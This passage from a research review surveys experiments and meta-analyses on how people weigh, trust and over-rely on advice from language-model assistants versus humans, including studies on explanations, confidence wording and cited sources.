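Fu and Hanaki later added advice from experts in linguistics and repeated the ChatGPT condition. Students gave ChatGPT less weight in the repeat than in the original experiment, although the task and the source of advice were the same. The weight they gave the experts fell between the two, so even within one laboratory, whether ChatGPT ranked above or below the experts depended on which ChatGPT result was used. In a version of the paper revised in February 2026, Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed over time, but the two groups of students may also have differed in other ways.

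Ethical advice is a harder test because it is both subjective and moral. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke had GPT-4 answer 20 questions from "The Ethicist", an advice column in The New York Times, in the columnist's style. Online participants who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice to the columnist's 59.6% of the time. A panel of clergy and academics found the two about equally useful.

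The researchers then divided nearly 650 other people into three groups. In the group that read only the dilemma and said whose advice they would rather have, 72% did not want the AI's. Among those who read both answers, 53% favoured the human one when the sources were named and 46% when they were not. Naming the sources made a difference of seven percentage points, much less than the 19-point gap between people who considered only the idea of AI advice and those who read the answers with the sources named. Some of that gap could reflect the change of question, because the first group chose an adviser and the others chose the more useful answer.

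Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, also asked people to evaluate answers, in this case to objective and subjective questions about economics. The preregistered experiment varied what participants knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. Antoniou found no evidence of aversion in their evaluations. Together with the Wharton results, this suggests that an answer's label has little influence once people can see the answer itself. It does not show that people will seek out a machine's advice or act on it.

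### When a language model makes mistakes

To repeat the 2015 error experiment with a language model, researchers would show some participants the model's mistakes, show others a person's mistakes, and show a third group neither. Every participant would then bet on either the model or the person. Zhang (2023) and Anthis and colleagues (2026) each tested part of this design with a generative AI system, but neither repeated all of it.

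The students in Zhang's study learned the right answer after every question, so they saw when their adviser was wrong. They gave more weight to advisers that had been accurate so far. For each ten-point rise in the accuracy that a student had reason to expect, the weight rose by 6.0 percentage points with the chatbot label and 5.1 with the expert label. The difference was not significant. In a further exploratory analysis, Zhang found that the most recent answer had more influence with the chatbot label. This is a weak sign that people react more sharply to a chatbot's mistakes than to an expert's. Every student received feedback, and none had to choose between betting on the chatbot and betting on a person.

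In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants bid less when the AI tool made more errors. This does not show that people forgive a machine less readily than a person, because the experiment included no human illustrator for comparison. People would presumably also pay less for a human illustrator who made more mistakes.

The Wharton results seem to reverse the 2015 finding, because people thought better of the AI after seeing its work. But the Wharton participants never saw any of GPT-4's answers proved wrong, since nobody can look up the right answer to an ethical dilemma the way they can check a forecast against what happened. Users also seldom learn whether the advice they get from assistants was the best available, at least for much of what they ask. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to accept algorithms more readily when errors go unseen, so by their reasoning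 people should be more willing to accept advice from assistants.

A full repeat would also need a comparison group that had never seen the assistant fail, and few regular users would qualify. Researchers could choose an unfamiliar task and show only some participants the model's record on it, but the others would still have to decide whether errors they had seen elsewhere were relevant to the new task.

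### Three attempts to pool the evidence

Three meta-analyses combine experiments that compared responses to AI with responses to people. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, examined when people favour one or the other. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, focused on consumers. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, asked which features of an AI system make people more willing to accept it. A negative d in the table means people responded less favourably to the AI.

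| Meta-analysis | Effects | Participants | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 if AI seems more capable and personalisation unnecessary; otherwise −0.50 |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

The averages of −0.21 and −0.15 are small, but the effects behind them vary widely. Li and colleagues' effects range from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter are above 0.26, which is a clear preference for AI. Qin and colleagues explain some of this spread by having coders rate each decision on whether people would see AI as more capable than humans and whether they would want personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives forecasting a product's sales as a case where people favour AI. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer, because they want personal treatment even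 when the system performs as well as a doctor.

Even when both conditions are met, which is the case most favourable to AI, some experiments would still find mild aversion. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, 80% of new studies in that case would be expected to give a d between −0.14 and 0.67 after outliers are removed, where a negative d indicates aversion.

Very little of this evidence concerns language models. The supplement lists no article later than 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. The −0.50 figure therefore describes responses to systems such as hiring software, service robots and self-driving cars. The list also includes the four original studies by Dietvorst, Logg, Castelo, Longoni and their colleagues, so the meta-analysis partly summarizes those results and is not an independent check on them. Zehnle and colleagues drew on two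 decades of experiments, most of them from before ChatGPT.

Li and colleagues distinguished general-purpose systems, such as ChatGPT, from systems built for one domain. Only 37 of their 287 effects (13%) came from general-purpose systems, and some of those may not have involved a language model. After adjusting for other features of the systems, tasks, participants and studies, they found that people preferred general-purpose AI by 0.28 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, the difference was 0.06 and not significant. The adjusted figure may be the better estimate if researchers tested general-purpose systems in less favourable settings, but with only 37 effects, it depends heavily on the statistical model used for the adjustment.

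Li and colleagues' other estimates are hard to apply to language models. People were less accepting of systems with a human appearance or human-like language, by 0.38 standard deviations, and more accepting of general-purpose systems by a similar amount. An assistant like ChatGPT is general-purpose and uses human-like language, so the two effects would roughly cancel out. Only 18 of the effects in Li and colleagues' analysis involved human-like systems, including those that merely looked human. By contrast, Castelo and colleagues had found that making an algorithm seem more human in its emotions increased its use for subjective tasks.

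Zehnle and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report that aversion has weakened over time. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, it approaches zero in the most recent studies, especially when people judge an AI's competence. Li and colleagues estimate that d rises by 0.02 a year, which over a decade would exceed the average aversion of 0.15. The trend fits the language-model experiments, but a trend across studies cannot show that language models caused the change. Zehnle and colleagues also found that effects were smaller in more realistic experiments, so a move towards realistic designs could produce part of such a trend even if attitudes stayed the same.

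### Lower acceptance in Switzerland

A Swiss survey, by contrast, found that people were less accepting of AI decisions after ChatGPT's release than before it. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 others in the summer of 2023. They weighted both samples to represent the Swiss population. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, including granting a loan, selecting a job applicant for interview, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner.

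Acceptance fell in most of the seven cases. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. With answers scored from 1 to 5, the average fell from about 2.77 to 2.60, a drop of roughly 0.13 standard deviations. This shift is small, but it happened within 18 months and is nearly as large as the average aversion in Li's meta-analysis.

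The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the fall, partly because it had no comparison group unaffected by the boom. Baumann and colleagues also note that Swiss news coverage of AI grew sharply over the period, and that reports of its failures may have made people more sceptical. Personal experience is unlikely to be the main reason, because by the second wave 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and only 15% used it regularly. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical.

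The survey and the experiments measured different things. Before asking their survey questions, Baumann and colleagues described AI as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, and gave examples such as Alexa, self-driving cars and facial recognition. They did not ask whether people would take advice from a chatbot, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day could still object to a machine deciding who leaves prison.

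### Advising and deciding

One explanation for the conflict is that people accept AI more readily as an adviser than as a decision-maker. In the broadest evidence for this, Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 standard deviations lower for systems that carry out decisions than for systems that only advise. The gap was significant with and without adjustment. This explanation also fits Longoni's finding that resistance to medical AI disappeared when a doctor made the final decision.

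The distinction between advising and deciding explains why the Swiss survey found more resistance than the advice experiments did, but it does not fully explain why resistance grew. Baumann and colleagues also asked who should make each decision. The most popular answer in both waves was a human with advice from an AI, chosen by 42% and then 41%. Support for letting an AI decide under human supervision fell from 30% to 26%. The share who wanted no AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%, so more people were ruling out even an advisory role in these decisions.

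In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025, *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*) found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. Both control and benefits affected whether people chose a human or an algorithm. In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income through either a human expert or an algorithm. For each option, the researchers independently varied control (whether it gave advice or acted automatically) and benefits (whether it promised a return of 3% or 21%). On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, which did not differ significantly from the midpoint of 4.

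That result suggests that some apparent aversion to machines is a reluctance to hand over control to anyone. Many older experiments mixed the two, for example by comparing a machine that acted alone with a person who could be questioned. The finding also fits an earlier paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which reported that people use an algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. However, Schaap's participants were choosing between imaginary investments and had no money at stake.

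Being the subject of a decision also differs from delegating one. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter sees sorting CVs as impersonal work that software does well, while the applicants see their applications as deeply personal and dislike the same software. In most of the Swiss scenarios, the respondent's position is closer to the applicant's. Li and colleagues' comparison of advising and acting does not capture this difference, because software can advise a recruiter and still affect an applicant. An experiment could test the two explanations separately by varying whether the AI advises or decides and whether the participant uses it or is assessed by it.

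### What people say and what they choose

Another possible explanation is that people claim to distrust AI but rely on it in practice. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used it. If so, the Swiss survey would measure opinions about AI but provide little evidence of how people use it.

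In the experiments covered by the meta-analyses, people were if anything more cautious about AI when they had to choose than when they gave an opinion. Li and colleagues found average effects of −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, which did not differ significantly. After adjustment, acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower for behaviour. Qin and colleagues likewise found a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour. But only seven of Li's 287 effects came from real-world settings, so "behaviour" mostly meant a choice in an experiment or an imagined scenario.

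The Wharton experiment suggests a different distinction. Its participants were all stating opinions, but they were much less favourable to AI advice as an idea than to particular pieces of it. Respondents to the Swiss survey were asked about AI decisions in the abstract, whereas Zhang's students and those in Osaka saw specific advice. Both kinds of result can be accurate, since someone may oppose using AI in medicine as a general policy and still find an assistant's explanation of a test result convincing.

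Many users of AI assistants have no human adviser who is as quick, cheap and available, so the popularity of these assistants does not show that people prefer them to a person.

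## Do fluent answers and general-purpose use change how people rely on AI?

Researchers have reason to doubt that findings on earlier decision aids and chatbots still apply to language model assistants, because these assistants write fluent prose and have a wide range of uses. In experiments, prose and conversation have had modest effects, mostly on whether people notice wrong information. The range of uses probably matters more, because it makes it hard for people to learn how often an assistant is wrong. The evidence for this is less direct, though, and much of it comes from models that have since been replaced.

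### The same words in different formats

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of format by keeping the words the same across formats. In two experiments, 1,222 people received short passages of general knowledge from what appeared to be a chatbot typing a reply, a voice assistant or a static online encyclopedia. On half the topics, the passages contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each passage was.

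People were best at telling sound passages from flawed ones when they read static text. They did worse with the voice assistant in both experiments, perhaps because they could not go back over the passage. They did significantly worse with the typing chatbot only in the second experiment. Familiar brand names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia made no difference. Because the words were identical, these experiments tested the effect of a conversational format, not the quality of the prose. Participants only watched or listened and could not ask questions.

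Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern. They showed 405 Polish speakers four health texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, keeping length and content as similar as they could. On a five-point credibility scale, the two false texts averaged 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as ChatGPT conversations and 2.83 as forum posts. The difference between the article and ChatGPT formats had an effect size (d) of about 0.45. The two true texts scored between 3.09 and 3.20 in every format. The conversational formats therefore made false claims harder to tell from true ones, but did not make people more trusting in general.

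Participants found false content more believable in the forum posts than in the ChatGPT texts, so the effect does not seem to depend on a language model. However, the forum post showed a username that suggested health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, so conversation was not the only difference between the formats. There were also only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and one playing down the need for blood pressure drugs, so a peculiarity of either could have shifted the averages. Participants who often used language models rated the ChatGPT texts about the same as those who rarely did, so experience did not appear to protect them.

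Conversation can also make people more alert to missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, participants judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant, sometimes without seeing its grade. They were more likely to mention the missing grade after a conversation than after a Yelp listing, and more likely still if the conversation included a pause. A chatbot that leaves something out of a smooth paragraph gives no signal like a pause, so this effect may not carry over to its users.

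### Discussing a loan decision

Other experiments let people interact with the system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, saw a prediction from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and then decided again. The researchers varied how participants could explore the reasons for the prediction.

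One group received no explanation. Another used a dashboard that showed, for example, which facts about the applicant had most influenced the prediction. Two groups got the same kinds of explanation from a scripted chatbot with buttons, and for one of these groups the chatbot also commented on the facts that participants had named as important. The last group typed questions to a GPT-4 agent, which chose among the same explanation methods and put the results into prose. Each group had 61 or 62 people.

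| Source of explanations | Average minutes spent | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 31% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 57% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 52 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot with comments | 45 | 57% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 62 | 57% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

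Relative self-reliance (keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong) was 0.11 with the GPT-4 agent, significantly lower than the 0.29 with the dashboard of explanations. But the dashboard involved no conversation, so the scripted chatbot is the closer comparison, and its 0.23 was not significantly different from the agent's score. The largest drop, from 0.57 to 0.29, came from adding the dashboard.

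People with the agent switched to the AI's answer in 57% of disagreements, the same rate as people with the dashboard, but they switched more often when the AI was wrong. In every group, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance added up to less than 1, which means participants tended to switch more readily when the AI was wrong than when it was right. The sum was lowest with the agent, at 0.59.

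These scores are rough because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's self-reliance score depends on three decisions at most. He and colleagues added the agent group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. The agent's users could type freely and read longer prose, and they spent almost three times as long on the study as people who got no explanations, so fatigue may have affected their scores.

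Despite the extra time, people with the agent had the poorest grasp of which facts had driven the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suggest that these people had an "illusion of explanatory depth", a feeling of understanding something better than one does. Accuracy suffered little and did not differ significantly between the groups, but all of them did worse than the AI would have done alone.

### Long and confident answers

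An AI assistant's answers vary more in length and tone than a cockpit alarm does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of both on 301 people, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Participants read a question and a model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

In the second experiment, each answer came in one of nine versions. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, a typical long version had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer.

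Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

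This design isolates length better than comparing a chatbot with a web page does, because the question and the answer stay the same. It does not fully separate length from content, since a longer explanation usually contains more reasons. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A specialist might get more out of a long explanation by spotting a faulty step.

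### Language models and search engines

Search engines are a more practical comparison, because people ask them many of the same questions they ask language models. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people compared pairs of cars for a delivery business and tried to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine, while others used a tool running on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose but could not hold a conversation.

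People using the GPT-3.5 tool took about half as long per task as people using a search engine (1.6 minutes compared with 3.4). On four easy tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. For the fifth task, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong. Accuracy on that task was 93% with the search engine but only 47% with GPT-3.5. Even so, the two groups gave their tools similar ratings for reliability.

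The 47% who chose the right car were the 24 of 51 GPT-3.5 users who received correct information. The other 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. Nobody asked again after a wrong answer. Whether the answer was correct depended largely on how people phrased their questions. Among those who asked only once, most who got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the instructions, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who broke the problem into four or more queries got correct figures.

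The rate of 27 out of 27 is higher than in Skitka's study, where students followed 65% of wrong directives. But those students could check their aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas these participants would think to ask again only if they suspected a mistake.

Spatharioti and colleagues measured the practical effect of replacing a search engine with a model that makes a particular mistake. Their experiment doesn't show that people believe a language model more readily than a web page, because the two groups saw different information, and people with the search engine may never have come across the wrong figure. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would have to put the same wrong figure on a web page and count how many people accepted it.

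They ran this experiment in spring 2023, when the tool could draw only on GPT-3.5's training. Many current assistants search the web before answering, and users can easily search for themselves. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether that solves the problem. They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong, and let them check anything they liked. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

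People still accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended much less on the answer than on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and some people always checked while others never did. People who consulted a second AI system were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. This is only a correlation, since people chose their own sources. Participants earned ten pence for each question they answered, apparently whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to check. People with money or health at stake might be more careful.

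Yazan and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and noted that average accuracy was similar with chatbots and search engines, but people found chatbots easier to use and felt more successful with them. Averages can hide the kind of difference Spatharioti and colleagues found, because an assistant that saves effort and is usually right will look good except on the questions it gets wrong.

Using an assistant may also leave people knowing less, and so less able to catch its next mistake. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from a language model's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when the core facts were the same. The proposed reason is that people who follow links have to find and combine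 the sources themselves.

### Learning how often a system is wrong

None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to learn much about a system from experience. Such learning is fairly simple with a decision aid that does one job, because each use tests the same ability and a user who finds out the results can keep a tally. After 100 uses of an aid that is right 94% of the time, as Skitka's was, the tally will usually be within about five percentage points of the true accuracy. The user can then apply it to the next case, which is of the same kind.

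People can still misjudge the figure, as Skitka's students did, but at least there is only one to learn.

A tally of a general-purpose assistant's errors on one task may not predict its error rate on another. Someone who uses an assistant for 20 unrelated tasks would need about 2,000 results to know each error rate as precisely as 100 results would show it for one task. For many tasks, they would never find out whether the answer was right. Li and colleagues estimate that people prefer general-purpose AI, other things being equal, but this preference doesn't show that people know where it fails.

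Suppose a user tests 100 of an assistant's spreadsheet formulas and finds that 95 work. The user then asks it 100 questions about tax rules, assuming it will again be right 95% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time on tax rules, the user will expect five errors and get 40.

The wrong figure also affects whether checking seems worthwhile. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and catches any error, and the user loses an hour to each uncaught error. At 95% accuracy, the user loses an average of three minutes per unchecked answer (5% of 60), so checking isn't worthwhile. At 60% accuracy, the average loss is 24 minutes. Over the 100 tax questions, a user who never checks loses 40 hours, while checking every answer would have taken a little over eight.

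A user who kept one tally for all the assistant's answers would be slow to correct this from experience. After ten tax questions with four known errors, the combined record would be 101 right answers out of 110, or 92%, while a separate tally for tax would be at 60%. A user who doesn't check the answers may not learn about the errors at all.

### What people infer from one answer

The user in this example carries trust from one task to an unrelated one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined whether real people do that. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

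For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate, so they were more discriminating than the user in the example. Those who did revise usually did so because the questions seemed related, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one.

This caution does not fully protect them, because questions that people see as related can be very different for a model. Llama 2, a model from Meta, solved a problem about saving and spending but failed a plain arithmetic problem. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but lost track in an almost identical one. Seeing the correct answers had made people more confident that the model would get the other questions right.

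As a result, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it for nothing else, and every answer will be right. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects. If they ask equal numbers of questions on each, a third of the answers will be wrong.

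Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by comparing people's expectations with the models' performance. GPT-4 matched expectations best for a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong, but worst for a user who insisted on 99% confidence. The reversal was tiny, with all eight scores at the 99% level between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated the expectations with a statistical model trained on the survey answers, and nobody in the study decided whether to use a language model.

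Those eight models are now out of date, and leading models answer most of the test questions correctly. Higher accuracy limits the damage from overconfidence. If a model is right at least 95% of the time on every task, even someone who trusts it completely will get wrong answers at most 5% of the time. Overconfidence remains a problem where performance is uneven, and the *International AI Safety Report* still described performance as uneven in 2026. People's expectations have probably changed too, and Vafa and colleagues recommended repeating the survey over time for that reason.

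### Consultants on a "jagged frontier"

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on how AI's uneven ability can affect work. The researchers randomly assigned 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, to do realistic tasks without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

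On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers chose another task because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, according to MIT Sloan.

The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks on which AI helps and tasks on which it does harm. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call it jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides. They argue that even specialists cannot easily tell where the boundary lies, because models have abilities that nobody deliberately gave them, their mistakes look plausible, and developers offer little guidance on what to use the models for. The consultants in their study relied on GPT-4 too much even though they were working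 in their own field on familiar kinds of assignment.

The harm on the last task resembles a commission error with an older decision aid, but it does not show that success on other tasks had made the consultants too trusting. To test that, researchers would need to give some consultants good experiences with GPT-4 and others bad ones, then set everyone the same new task. The evidence of harm also comes from one task, which the researchers selected for the purpose, so we can infer little from it about how often consultants would meet such tasks in an ordinary week.

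This boundary applies to GPT-4 in 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe it as expanding, and a newer model might handle the last task well. That is mostly good for users, but it also makes their past experience a less reliable guide. Someone who learned in 2023 not to use GPT-4 for a certain kind of analysis may now be doing that analysis by hand when a newer model could do it well.

### Judging advice one answer at a time

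People may not use an assistant's track record much even when they have one. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, asked 490 people in Britain about everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that it could sell for $300 online. After giving a first answer, participants tried an assistant called AdviceAI by asking it about two problems of their choice, then read its advice on another dilemma.

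For half of the participants, the researchers had instructed the model behind AdviceAI to give useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants in this group rated the quality of its advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 among those who received sensible advice.

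Everyone then read a sensible-looking paragraph of advice on the original dilemma, which argued for either the selfish or the generous choice, and answered again. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on a 100-point scale. Having earlier seen AdviceAI give bad advice, such as recommending potted plants, made no significant difference compared with having seen it at its best.

By contrast, people in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues became less willing to use a forecasting model after seeing it make errors, and Zhang's students gave more weight to advisers with a better record. But Zhang's students had feedback on many similar questions. The people using AdviceAI had seen only three replies, on unrelated problems, and a moral dilemma has no answer key. They may reasonably have decided they could judge the final paragraph for themselves.

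In a third study, Landes and colleagues found that recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than those with none, although absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive. They conclude that people defer to an assistant one response at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. This seems to conflict with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raised confidence. However, the two studies measured different things, since a reader can think an answer is more likely to be correct without changing their own view of what is right.

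How people judged AdviceAI also suggests why fluency and general-purpose use may matter more together than separately. Someone who has no useful record of an assistant's performance on a new task has to judge it by the answer alone. That helps them catch an absurd suggestion, such as interpretive dance, but helps much less with a plausible wrong figure for a car's cargo space. Researchers could test this by showing people a long record of an assistant's results, on either the same task or a different one, and then varying only how fluent its next wrong answer is. If the explanation is right, fluency should matter less to people who saw results from the same task.

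## Do the known remedies for misplaced reliance still work?

Researchers tried to help people rely on earlier decision aids at the right times by explaining the advice, showing the aid's confidence, making people think before they saw the advice, or letting them adjust it. Researchers have since tried most of these remedies with language models. Training is another remedy, but in Qazi's trial wrong recommendations misled physicians even after 20 hours of it.

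Anything that makes people distrust all advice will make them follow wrong advice less often. A remedy improves their judgment only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

### Explanations

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A narrow AI model recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some participants also saw highlighted passages or short arguments supporting the recommendation.

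Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy, which on the beer reviews was 89% without them and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the recommendation was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues connect this pattern to psychological research in which people agreed with an explained claim even when the explanation was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped even when the recommendation was wrong. Neither presenting the case for the second most likely answer nor using explanations written by a person significantly improved accuracy.

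Explanations can help if they make it easy to check the advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

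The form of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers wrote the path out as a list of directions, people accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

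An assistant's explanation is usually more like the list of directions than the drawn path, because it is prose and the reader may need outside knowledge to check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages participants' accuracy over the questions Theta got right and those it got wrong.

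| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, much as they had with the older AI. The increase was larger for right answers, so accuracy rose slightly. Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, partly because of the questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had got right. Many participants probably already had the wrong answer in mind, as with Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

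Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer. However, the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. If newer models contradict themselves less, readers will have fewer such clues to the errors that remain.

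### Cited sources

Older decision aids seldom cited sources. The closest equivalent was the gauges in Skitka's experiment. Links take longer to check than gauges and may be wrong themselves. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

People opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that included links. Those who did could usually find the truth, because the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on the question if the answer had sources and 0.89 minutes if it didn't. In written comments, 45 participants reported rejecting answers that conflicted with the sources.

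Assistants usually explain their answers, so the useful comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. Adding sources to an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and left agreement with right answers about the same. That is a real improvement, but people still agreed with most of the wrong answers.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

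The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows how sources can both help and mislead. The researchers built a system called CORA, which searches medical guidelines and a textbook. It gives the most relevant passages to a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which answers the question and cites the passages it used.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 questions. For each question, they first answered alone and then saw CORA's answer. They had to judge whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own. The researchers hid the names of the sources and highlighted the relevant sentences.

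Across all 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64% (110 of 171 cases) and relative self-reliance was 65% (31 of 48).

Both figures depended heavily on whether the physicians thought the citations supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they thought at least one did, compared with 17 of 50 (34.0%) if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their right answer in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) if they thought at least one citation supported CORA, compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) if they thought none did.

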